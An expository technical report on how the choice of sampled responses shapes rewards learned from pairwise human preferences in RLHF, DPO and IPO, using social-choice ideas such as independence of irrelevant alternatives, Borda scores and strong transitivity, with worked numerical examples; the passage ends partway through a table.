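# How Sampled Alternatives Shape a Learned Reward: Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Preference-Based Training

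## Reward models trained on comparisons, and what independence of irrelevant alternatives means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to many such picks, and then train the model to produce responses with a high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say the method was central to developing models such as InstructGPT.

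Annotators often disagree, sometimes through carelessness but also because people of different backgrounds have different views of what a good answer is. A single reward for all of them is therefore a collective ranking of responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats fitting this reward as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A well-known requirement in that field is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means roughly that the comparison of two options should not depend on a third. Rewards learned from pooled comparisons can break this requirement, because whether one response outranks another can depend on which other responses the developers happened to sample, even if no annotator changes their mind.

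### The pipeline for one prompt

For a single prompt, a language model can be treated as a probability distribution over responses. This distribution is called the policy, π, and π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y. Developers usually start from a model that they have already trained to imitate demonstrations written by people. Liu and colleagues explain that developers train it further because good demonstrations are expensive, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

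To collect comparisons, developers draw two responses from a probability distribution μ, called the sampler, and an annotator chooses between them. The preference probability P(y ≻ z) is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z. A value of 0.6 could mean either that every annotator prefers y 60% of the time, or that 60% of annotators always prefer y and the other 40% always prefer z.

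The usual way from preference probabilities to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If the reward gap r(y) − r(z) is 0, y wins 50 per cent of the time; if it is 1, about 73 per cent; and if it is 2, about 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. Under the model, the gap equals the log-odds of y over z, log[P(y ≻ z)/P(z ≻ y)].

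Developers find the rewards by minimising the logistic loss, which adds up, over all recorded comparisons with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻,

log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))).

The loss is small when winners have much higher rewards than losers. With unlimited data, and with a separate adjustable reward for each response, Halpern and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as an average over pairs from the sampler:

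L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z drawn from μ.

Two ingredients enter this formula from different places. The preference probabilities come from the annotators. The weight of each pair comes from the sampler, since a pair turns up in proportion to μ(y) times μ(z), and the developers decide what μ is. (In practice the reward model is itself a large neural network with a single number as its output, so rewards for different responses cannot move freely.)

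In the last stage developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The reference policy π_ref is the fixed earlier model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The tilt strength η sets how strongly training pushes towards high reward. Halpern and colleagues write β for η, while others write β for the penalty weight 1/η. The best policy is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)). If two responses differ in reward by 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 1.6 at η = 1 and by about 148 at η = 10. A slight misordering of rewards can therefore greatly change what the model writes.

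Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to get the reward, r(y) = (1/η) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, and puts that expression into the same logistic loss. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, DPO inherits the problem of combining conflicting preferences, because it still fits one set of reward differences to everyone's choices.

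### Where the compared responses come from

With on-policy sampling, developers draw the responses from the model they are training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) contrasts this with offline training on a fixed dataset. It also describes iterative schemes in which the current policy generates new pairs, annotators or a substitute for them label the pairs, and the developers train again. In these schemes, μ changes every round.

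Other datasets contain responses from several models. PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the outputs of many language models, is the running example in the survey by Liu and colleagues. In one comparison, about who the president of South Africa is, the annotator preferred a longer reply from GPT-4, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, to Flan-T5-XXL's answer, "Jacob Zuma". The responses in such a dataset are sampled from a mixture of the models' output distributions, in proportions that the dataset's creators chose.

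Even a single model gives an uneven sample. Halpern and colleagues observe that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, so the same answer appears many times in different words. How often it appears reflects the sampling and filtering as much as anybody's preferences. Sampling at a low temperature also concentrates μ on the model's most likely responses, while a high temperature spreads it out.

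### Luce's property, Arrow's condition and sampler invariance

Three distinct requirements go by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and papers on RLHF do not always keep them apart.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated his version of independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1959, for one chooser who picks from a menu. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to be the same in every menu that contains both. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they still pick tea twice as often as coffee when juice is also available, however often they pick juice. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, give an equivalent form in which each option has a fixed positive score, and the chance of choosing it is its score divided by the total score of all options on the menu. The Bradley–Terry model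 is this rule for a menu of two options.

The economist Kenneth Arrow was concerned with rules that turn many people's rankings into a collective one. His condition, in the standard form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), compares two sets of rankings over the same alternatives. If each person ranks x against y in the same way in both, the rule must also order x against y in the same way in both. The menu never changes here. What changes is how people rank the other alternatives. (Arrow proved that, with more than two alternatives, no rule can meet this condition together with a few others that look just as mild.)

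This report is about sampler invariance. This property requires that the learned order of any two responses stay the same when μ changes but the people and the set of responses do not.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences with a small example. Of five people choosing between red and blue, two prefer red and three prefer blue, so a reward learned from their choices puts blue ahead. When green is added, the two who prefer red rank the colours red, green, blue, and the three who prefer blue rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairs and all people, red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. If the sampler draws the colours equally often, the learned reward follows these counts, so red now comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

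Arrow's condition, as he framed it, can fail even when all three colours are present throughout. If the two red supporters start with the ranking red, blue, green, then blue has 8 wins and red has 7. If those two people then move green above blue, red has 7 wins and blue has 6, so the order flips although all five people still rank red against blue as before. Sampler invariance can fail too. With the final rankings fixed, a sampler that hardly ever produces green gives a reward with blue on top, while one that produces the three colours equally often gives a reward with red on top.

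Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain the property in prose as indifference to whether a third option is present, and then define it formally as Arrow does. Arrow also motivated his condition with an example in which an option disappears. A candidate dies after the poll, and the natural reading is that everyone's preferences stay the same while the set of candidates shrinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another, and that Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later took the contrary view.

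The word "irrelevant" can also be disputed. Gerry Mackie has objected that Arrow's condition excludes information that is relevant in any ordinary sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, the condition forbids the collective ranking of Gore and Bush to depend on how voters ranked Nader, who was on the ballot. A similar argument applies to rewards, since how people rank green may be evidence of how much they care about red and blue. This is a reason to use comparisons with green, but not to give green more weight because a model at a certain temperature produced it more often. Sampler invariance rules out only the latter kind of dependence.

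### How a mixture breaks a property that each group has

Disagreement alone is enough to break Luce's property in pooled data. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size and two menus, one with a, b and c and one with a, b and d. The entries are the chances of choosing each option, in that order.

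| Menu | Group one | Group two | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | 0.245, 0.305, 0.45 |
| a, b, d | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 |

Group one chooses a and b in the ratio 2 to 3 from both menus, and group two chooses them in the ratio 9 to 1, so each group satisfies Luce's property. The mixture of the two groups does not, because b is chosen more often than a when c is the third option, but a is chosen much more often than b when d is the third option. The paper rounds 0.245 to 0.25 and 0.305 to 0.3, which does not affect the reversal.

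This happens because the third option draws unequally from the two groups. Nine in ten members of group two pick c when they can, so the people still choosing between a and b come mostly from group one, which leans towards b. Option d takes half of group one and nobody from group two, so the people who remain are mostly from group two, which strongly prefers a.

An individual can also violate the property, when the other options change how they compare a pair. Corrêa and colleagues tested for this in surveys that asked which of several foods was most similar to a target food. They rejected Luce's property even for randomly assembled menus, with an aggregate p-value of 0.0056 on their Bayesian test. A mixed population was probably not the cause, since their test for one did not detect it once they removed a single outlier from the 148 participants. They expect similarity judgements to be less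 subjective than preferences, so their finding of a uniform population does not carry over to annotators who compare answers to contested questions.

### Why a single pair looks immune and the fit is not

An annotator in the pipeline sees only two responses, so there is no third option to draw anyone away from either. In one sense, then, irrelevant alternatives cannot do any harm. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that Luce's axiom is "vacuous for binary choice" because, with only two options on each menu, there is no larger menu to compare. P(a ≻ b) is a fact about the annotators and does not depend on which other responses the developers sampled.

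The trouble starts when a single set of rewards has to account for several pairs at once. Three responses make three pairs but leave only two reward differences to adjust, because the gap between a and b must equal the gap between a and d minus the gap between b and d. In terms of probabilities this is Luce's product rule:

P(a ≻ b) P(b ≻ d) P(d ≻ a) = P(b ≻ a) P(d ≻ b) P(a ≻ d).

For any three responses A, B and C, the probability that A is preferred to B, times the probability that B is preferred to C, times the probability that C is preferred to A, must equal the product of the three reverse probabilities. Every population that fits the Bradley–Terry model obeys this rule, but mixtures of such populations generally do not.

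Suppose the two groups in the table keep their scores from the second menu and compare the options in pairs. Group one prefers a to b with probability 0.4 and group two with probability 0.9, so the pooled probability is 0.65. The same calculation gives pooled probabilities of 0.643 that a beats d and 0.688 that b beats d. The two products are 0.160 and 0.070, so the rule fails.

In log-odds, the direct comparison puts a ahead of b by 0.62. The comparisons with d put a ahead of d by 0.59 and b ahead of d by 0.79, which implies that b is ahead of a by 0.20. No assignment of rewards can match all three pairs, so minimising the loss produces a compromise that weights each pair by how often it was sampled. Even if each annotator answers every question the same way, the learned rewards put a ahead by nearly 0.62 when the sampler almost never draws d, and b ahead by about 0.20 when almost every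 comparison includes d.

Adding d to a menu of a and b makes the pooled choices favour a, but filling the comparisons with d makes the learned reward favour b. On the menu, half of group one chooses d, so group two's preference for a decides the result. In pairs, group two always picks a or b over d, so its choices against d don't show which of a and b it prefers, and group one's mild preference for b decides. A test of Luce's property on menus would therefore have been a poor guide to how changing the sampler affects the reward, including the direction of the effect.

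*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that drops Luce's property and allows people's valuations of different responses to be correlated. It proves that pairwise data alone cannot reveal those correlations. A developer with only pairwise data may therefore be able to see that the product rule fails, but not which tastes go together in the population. Comparisons of more than two responses at a time can help.

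If the pooled probabilities satisfy the product rule for every three responses, one set of rewards fits all pairs exactly. Then, with enough data and a reward that can be set separately for each response, the weights make no difference, so any sampler that covers all the responses leads to the same rewards. The sampler affects the rewards when a single reward scale cannot exactly fit the pooled preferences of a population that does not share one.

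## The learned reward scores a response against whatever else was sampled

When no single reward scale fits every pair, the learned rewards rank responses by their average win rate against random draws from the sampler. A different sampler changes which responses they are compared against, so the ranking can change.

The Borda score of a response y against the sampler is

S(y) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z),

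where the sum runs over all responses z, and P(y ≻ y) counts as ½. It is the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random draw from the sampler. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the eighteenth century promoted a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Borda's rule counts all rivals equally. Here each rival counts in proportion to how often the sampler produces it.

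### Setting the derivative to zero

Take a response y that the sampler sometimes draws, and raise r(y) slightly while every other reward stays fixed. In comparisons between y and some other response z, annotators pick y with probability P(y ≻ z). Each such pick adds −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) to the loss, and the derivative of that term is −(1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))). The rest of the time annotators pick z, and the derivative of the corresponding term is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Weighting the two by their probabilities, and writing σ for σ(r(y) − r(z)) and P for P(y ≻ z), gives

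−P(1 − σ) + (1 − P)σ = σ − P.

The effect of z on r(y) is therefore the win probability that the rewards imply minus the actual one. If the rewards overstate how often y beats z, lowering r(y) reduces this part of the loss. Since the pair turns up in proportion to μ(y)μ(z), the whole derivative is

∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) Σ μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every y. Dividing by μ(y) and moving the second term across gives

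Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = S(y).

The left side is y's win rate against the sampler according to the fitted rewards, and the right side is its actual win rate. The fit has to get this average right for every response, but it can get individual pairs wrong as long as the errors cancel.

To derive an order from this equation, Halpern and colleagues define F(t) = Σ μ(z) σ(t − r(z)), the win rate that a response with reward t would have. F is the same function for all responses, and it increases with t because σ is increasing. Since S(y) = F(r(y)), one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

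The gap between the scores of two responses x and y splits into a direct and an indirect part:

S(x) − S(y) = [μ(x) + μ(y)] [P(x ≻ y) − ½] + Σ μ(z) [P(x ≻ z) − P(y ≻ z)],

where the last sum leaves out x and y. People's direct choices between x and y enter only through the first term, and its weight is the probability that the sampler draws one of the two. All the remaining weight goes to how each of them fares against other responses.

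### An example with three responses

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then P(A ≻ B) = 0.6, P(A ≻ C) = 0.6 and P(B ≻ C) = 1. If c is the probability that the sampler draws C, the formula gives

S(A) − S(B) = 0.1(1 − c) − 0.4c.

A comes first only if c is below 0.2. The table shows the scores and fitted rewards for three samplers that draw A and B equally often, with the reward of C set at 0.

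| Share of C | S(A) | S(B) | S(C) | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.260 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 | 1.24 | 1.55 |

Everybody ranks C below B, so no one would want the trained model to give C when it could give B. Yet the share of C in the sample decides whether A or B has the higher reward. This happens because B always beats C, while A beats it 60% of the time, so opponents drawn from C give B an advantage of 40 percentage points. Opponents drawn from A and B give A an advantage of only 10 points, so one draw of C offsets four draws of A or B.

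The errors of the fit show how this happens. Under uniform sampling, the fitted rewards imply that A beats B 42% of the time instead of the true 60%, A beats C 78% instead of 60%, and B beats C 82% instead of 100%. Each error is about 18 points, and the two errors for each response cancel. When c is 0.1, comparisons between A and B are much more common than comparisons with C, so the fit matches them more closely. It now implies that A beats B 55% of the time, and the larger errors, about 22 points, are on the pairs that include C.

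Some people would defend putting B first, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda's rule favours such broadly acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support, and they mention the standard criticism that the rule rewards bland answers. On either view, the choice between A and B doesn't depend on how often C is sampled.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a population with the same preference probabilities as the example above, except that b beats c 90% of the time instead of always. Response a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and in every pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. Under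 uniform sampling, the learned reward still ranks b first, because b has a Borda score of 0.60 and a has 0.57. By the gap formula, a would rank first if the sampler drew c less than a quarter of the time.

### Where the result comes from and what it assumes

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between implied and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. In a tournament, the players' strengths are chosen so that each player's expected number of wins equals their actual number. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, so they treated the equation as a way to estimate real strengths.

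In 2009, Lowell Anderson and colleagues came closest to the form given here, in a paper relating Borda voting to Zermelo's method. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for training from human feedback, with pairs drawn uniformly. They credit Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with similar results from 2014. When annotators disagree, there may be no such strength for the fit to recover.

The derivation assumes unlimited data. With a finite dataset, recorded wins replace the preference probabilities, which adds noise. Collecting more comparisons from the same sampler removes the noise, but the rewards then rank responses by their Borda scores against that sampler.

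It also assumes that developers can set the reward of each response separately and draw both members of a pair independently from μ. Because the draws are independent, every response is compared against the same mix of alternatives. If some responses were compared against weaker alternatives than others, F would no longer be the same function for all of them, and the order of the rewards could differ from the order of the average win rates. A response that the sampler never draws does not enter the loss, so the data do not determine its reward.

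The result depends on counting a response as tied with itself. Suppose the sampler draws A 90% of the time, B 10% and C never, and 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The Borda scores are 0.51 for A and 0.41 for B, which is the right order. Without the ties, the sums would be 0.06 and 0.36, and B would wrongly come first.

The loss must also have a minimum at finite rewards. If B and C were the only responses, everyone would choose B, and widening the gap between their rewards would always reduce the loss further. In the example, A prevents this because some annotators prefer C to A and some prefer A to B. To guarantee a minimum, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared rewards, and they prove that the rewards still follow the Borda order under uniform sampling. The same proof does not work for an uneven sampler, because the penalty then adds a term proportional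 to r(y)/μ(y) to the win-rate equation. This term pulls the rewards of rarely drawn responses more strongly towards zero, so two responses with similar Borda scores can swap order.

Finally, the labels have to be the choices of individual annotators. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting rewards to these labels leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A would win both of its contests, but the labels would no longer show that B beats C unanimously while A beats C by 60 to 40.

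Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result on a synthetic problem in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 has value a. From 0.8 upwards, its value is either 2a or 0, depending on a coin flip that the data do not record. Every option's average value is therefore a, so option 1 is best on average. Under uniform sampling, the Borda score rises to 0.9 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at 1. The learned values closely followed the Borda score, not the average value. The experiment did not vary the sampler, but according to the formula, option 1 would overtake the options just below 0.8 if more than two-thirds of the sampled options came from the range above 0.8.

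### The exception: when the sampler makes no difference

The derivative shows why the sampler has no effect on the rewards when the pooled preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Rewards that reproduce every preference probability make every bracket zero, whatever weight the sampler gives it. Because the loss is convex, the minimum is unique up to an added constant as long as the sampler has full support, meaning that every response has some chance of being drawn.

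Conversely, if a single set of rewards minimised the loss for every full-support sampler, the weighted sum of the brackets would have to be zero for every choice of weights. That is possible only if each bracket is zero, which means that the pooled preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Keeping only the order of the rewards is a weaker requirement, and some populations that don't fit the model meet it under every sampler. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call the invariance "fragile" because it depends on a strict assumption.

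A pooled population usually violates this assumption even if every person in it satisfies it. For each person, the reward gap between responses A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But pooling averages probabilities, and the logistic function flattens towards 0 and 1. Doubling a person's reward gap from 4 to 8 raises their probability of choosing the better response only from 0.982 to 0.9997, which barely changes the average. The gaps inferred from the averaged probabilities therefore no longer add up.

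*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size, one that values three responses at 1, 2 and 3, and another that values them at 1, 2 and 4. In the pooled data, the log-odds are 1.00 for the second response over the first and 1.42 for the third over the second. These add up to 2.42, but the log-odds for the third over the first are 2.40. No single set of rewards therefore fits the pooled choices exactly, even though the groups agree on the order and differ only on how good the third response is.

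Here the misfit is too small to matter much. It is far larger in the example with A, B and C, where the two sides of the product rule are 0.24 and 0. (Annotators who always follow their ranking are a limiting case of the Bradley–Terry model, with very large gaps between rewards.)

Disagreement does not always cause a misfit. If half the population has exactly the opposite values from the other half, every pooled probability is ½. The Bradley–Terry model fits this perfectly by giving all responses equal rewards, so the sampler has no effect.

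A mixture can also arise among annotators who agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves has to combine two standards, even if every annotator applies each standard the same way.

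### IPO and DPO

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the policy directly on comparisons without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Its objective is to maximise

E[P(y ≻ z)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and z from μ.

For a given y, averaging P(y ≻ z) over the sampler gives S(y). The objective is therefore the usual one for training a policy on a reward, with the Borda score as the reward, and the best policy is

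π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η S(y)).

Chen and colleagues write the scores as Pμ, the product of the preference matrix P and the sampler's probabilities μ. The solution, π ∝ π_ref · exp(ηPμ), therefore depends explicitly on the sampler.

In practice developers do not know the preference probabilities, so they fit the policy to recorded choices. Let h(y) = (1/η) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the same implied reward as in DPO. IPO minimises the average of

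(h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) − ½)²

over winners y⁺ and losers y⁻. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ μ(z) [½ + h(y) − h(z)] = S(y).

This is the win-rate equation with the straight line ½ + t in place of the logistic function σ(t). Both methods match each response's average win rate against the sampler and differ only in how they turn reward gaps into probabilities. With the straight line, the equation has the explicit solution h(y) = S(y) + constant.

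Because DPO keeps the logistic loss, its implied rewards satisfy the original win-rate equation. In the example, they are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B under uniform sampling, the same as those of a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO's implied rewards follow the order of the Borda scores against the sampling distribution, but they know of no general formula for the rewards themselves. The proof concerns the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, so the most probable response can still be one that the reference policy favoured.

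DPO ranks the responses in the same order as IPO, but the gaps between them differ in size. At η = 10 and under uniform sampling, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.51 and DPO by about 0.05. When C makes up a tenth of the sample, the factors are 1.65 for IPO and about 8 for DPO. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far IPO can move the policy at a given η.

Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the sampler can affect how strongly IPO favours one response over another. Suppose three responses have values 6, 5 and 0. Under DPO, the implied gap between the top two is 1 for any full-support sampler. Under IPO, it is 0.23 if the sampler almost never draws the worst response, and 0.03 if the sampler draws that response 90% of the time, because both good responses almost always beat it. The order of the top two stays the same. IPO's gaps would be independent of the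 sampler only if preference probabilities were linear in the values.

Azar and colleagues also describe a family of objectives that replace P(y ≻ z) with an increasing function of it. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents standard RLHF and DPO as the member of this family that uses the log-odds. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, adds that this equivalence requires the Bradley–Terry assumption. That condition matters greatly in the example with A, B and C, where everyone prefers B to C and the log-odds of B over C are therefore infinite. The log-odds objective would put B infinitely far ahead of A under any sampler that ever draws C, while DPO puts A ahead whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the sample.

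A small change in the sampler can reverse DPO's order. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally large groups. One values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The sampler draws the first two responses equally often. When the third response's share rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from favouring the second response to favouring the first. The first two are almost tied in direct comparison, with 49.8% of choices going to the first, so the third response reverses their order once its share passes about 3.7%. Shirali and colleagues stress that the switch would happen even with infinite data that covered every response.

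## When a change in the sampled responses reverses a ranking

Two responses can swap places when the sampler changes only if one does better against some alternatives and the other does better against others. To see this, subtract the Borda score of y′ from that of y:

S(y) − S(y′) = Σ μ(z) D(z), where D(z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(y′ ≻ z).

D(z) measures how much better y does than y′ against z. It depends only on the annotators, and the gap between the scores of y and y′ is the average of D(z) over the responses the sampler draws. If D(z) is never negative, neither is the average, so no sampler can put y′ ahead. If D(z) is negative for some z, a sampler that draws that z often enough puts y′ first.

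When z is y or y′, D(z) equals P(y ≻ y′) − ½. So if the learned order goes against the majority, a sampler that mostly draws y and y′ would reverse it.

The table gives D(z) for the earlier example, in which 60% of annotators rank the three responses A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A.

| Pair | D(A) | D(B) | D(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| A over C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
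| B over C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the first row has a negative entry, so changing the sampler can reverse the order of A and B, but C comes last under every full-support sampler. The gap between B and C can still become very small if the sampler almost always draws A, because B and C do equally well against A.

The test also gives the share of z at which the ranking reverses. Suppose z favours y′ by e, and the other responses, in fixed proportions to one another, favour y by d on average. Then y′ overtakes y when z's share of the sampled responses exceeds d/(d + e). For A and B, this threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or one fifth.

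### How large a share the other responses need

If each annotator follows a ranking, D(z) depends only on the people who place z between the two responses. Someone who ranks both y and y′ above z would pick either of them over z, and someone who ranks both below z would pick neither. D(z) is therefore the share of people who rank y above z and z above y′, minus the share who rank y′ above z and z above y. In the example, 40% of people rank B above C and C above A, and nobody ranks A above C and C above B, so D(C) is −0.4.

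This limits how easily other responses can overturn a majority. No z can favour y′ by more than the share of people who prefer y′ to y. Let p be the share who prefer y, with p above ½, and let s be the combined share of all responses other than y and y′ in the sample. The gap is then at least

(1 − s)(p − ½) − s(1 − p) = p − ½ − s/2.

So y stays ahead as long as s is below 2p − 1, the margin between the two camps. Other responses must make up more than 20% of the sample to overturn a 60–40 majority, and in the example C overturns it as soon as its share passes 20%. The bound also holds for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, because adding suitable random noise to each response's value and ranking the results reproduces their choice probabilities.

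The bound is useful for a prompt with a few possible answers, if paraphrases count as the same response. When a model can produce thousands of substantially different responses, any two of them make up a tiny part of the sample, so s is close to 1 and the bound rules out a reversal only for pairs on which almost everyone agrees.

Chen and colleagues prove two facts about IPO that hold for any sampler. If more people come to prefer y to y′ and nothing else changes, training does not shift the policy from y towards y′. And if two samplers lead to the same policy, any mixture of them leads to that policy too. Similarly, if two samplers rank a pair of responses in the same order, any mixture of them keeps that order, because the gap is linear in μ. These mixture results apply when developers draw both responses from the mixture, so that some comparisons are between responses from different sources.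 They do not cover joining two separately collected datasets, which contains no such comparisons.

### Rankings that no sampler can reverse

If every annotator prefers y to y′, none can rank y′ above z and z above y. D(z) is then never negative, and D(y) is ½, so y has the higher reward under every full-support sampler. Halpern and colleagues note that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but say a method that contradicts a unanimous preference ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus.

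The argument requires each annotator's choices to form a consistent ranking. They may not if people compare y with z on tone but y′ with z on accuracy. Everyone might then pick y over y′, while more people pick y′ over z than y over z. If the sampler mostly draws z, the learned reward would put y′ first.

A whole ranking can also be safe when people disagree. Number the responses so that a majority, or at least half, prefers each response to every later one. The preferences are strongly transitive if, for any i < j < k, P(i ≻ k) is at least as large as both P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k). In other words, majorities do not shrink as responses get further apart in the order. To check that i stays ahead of j, compare how the two do against each possible k:

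- If k comes after j, then P(i ≻ k) is at least P(j ≻ k), by definition.
- If k lies between them, i wins at least half of its comparisons with k, and j wins at most half.
- If k comes before i, then P(k ≻ j) is at least P(k ≻ i), so j does no better against k than i does.

If k is i or j, D(k) is P(i ≻ j) − ½, which is also nonnegative, so every pair passes the test. Chen and colleagues state this result for IPO. It also holds for the Bradley–Terry fit and DPO because they order responses by the same scores as IPO.

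Strong transitivity is also necessary for a population's learned ranking to stay the same under every full-support sampler. If one ranking holds under all of them, D(z) can never be negative for any pair in it, and these inequalities, written out, are the definition of strong transitivity.

Strong transitivity is a much weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier population of two groups, one group valued three responses at 1, 2 and 3, and the other valued them at 1, 2 and 4. That population does not fit the Bradley–Terry model, but its largest majority is between the best and the worst response, so changing the sampled responses cannot reverse its ranking. The population with A, B and C violates strong transitivity. Majorities rank the responses A, B, C, but only 60% prefer A to C, while everyone prefers B to C.

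If the majorities form a cycle, the sampler determines the entire order, so changing the sampler can reverse any ranking. Suppose a share ½ + a of people prefers response 1 to 2, the same share prefers 2 to 3, and the same share prefers 3 to 1. The score of response 1 is then ½ + a[μ(2) − μ(3)], and the other two scores follow the same pattern. If the sampler draws all three equally often, they tie. If it draws response 1 with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each, response 3 comes first, because it beats the response that the sampler draws most.

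It is unclear how often real preferences are strongly transitive. Chen and colleagues built preference matrices for sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of model responses that people scored on several qualities. They worked with 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 with cycles. These counts are weak evidence of how common reversals are, because they left out matrices that are transitive but not strongly so, like the one for A, B and C. They also derived the probabilities from differences between scores on a randomly chosen quality, not from disagreement between annotators.

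### What a fixed sampler cannot guarantee

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampler, some population has a Condorcet winner to which IPO does not give the highest probability. They assume a uniform reference policy, so the trained policy ranks responses by their Borda scores.

For any full-support sampler over three responses, they construct preferences that defeat it. Response 1 beats each of the others with probability ½ + μ(3)/4, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability ½ + [2μ(1) + 2μ(2) + μ(3)]/4. For the pair of 1 and 2, D is then μ(3)/4 against either of the two and −[μ(1) + μ(2)]/2 against response 3. The average is

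−μ(3)[μ(1) + μ(2)]/4,

which is always negative, so response 2 comes out ahead. Under uniform sampling, response 1 wins 58% of its comparisons with each rival and response 2 beats response 3 92% of the time. The Borda scores are 0.556 for response 1 and 0.611 for response 2.

This is a worst-case result, and how much it matters depends on how often the sampler draws the third response. If it does so only 1% of the time, response 1 beats response 2 by 50.25% to 49.75% in the construction. A sampler that rarely draws other responses can therefore misrank two responses only when people are almost evenly split between them, as the bound above implies. If the sampler almost always draws the Condorcet winner, the learned reward ranks it first, but choosing such a sampler requires knowing something about people's preferences beforehand.

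Chen and colleagues also show how far the best response can fall in the ranking. In their construction, response 1 narrowly beats every other response, while each of the others beats every response below it almost unanimously. The table shows a case with four responses, with narrow majorities of 51% and large ones of 99%. In each row, the sampler almost always draws one particular response.

| Response drawn | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Place of 1 |
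|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | First |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Second |
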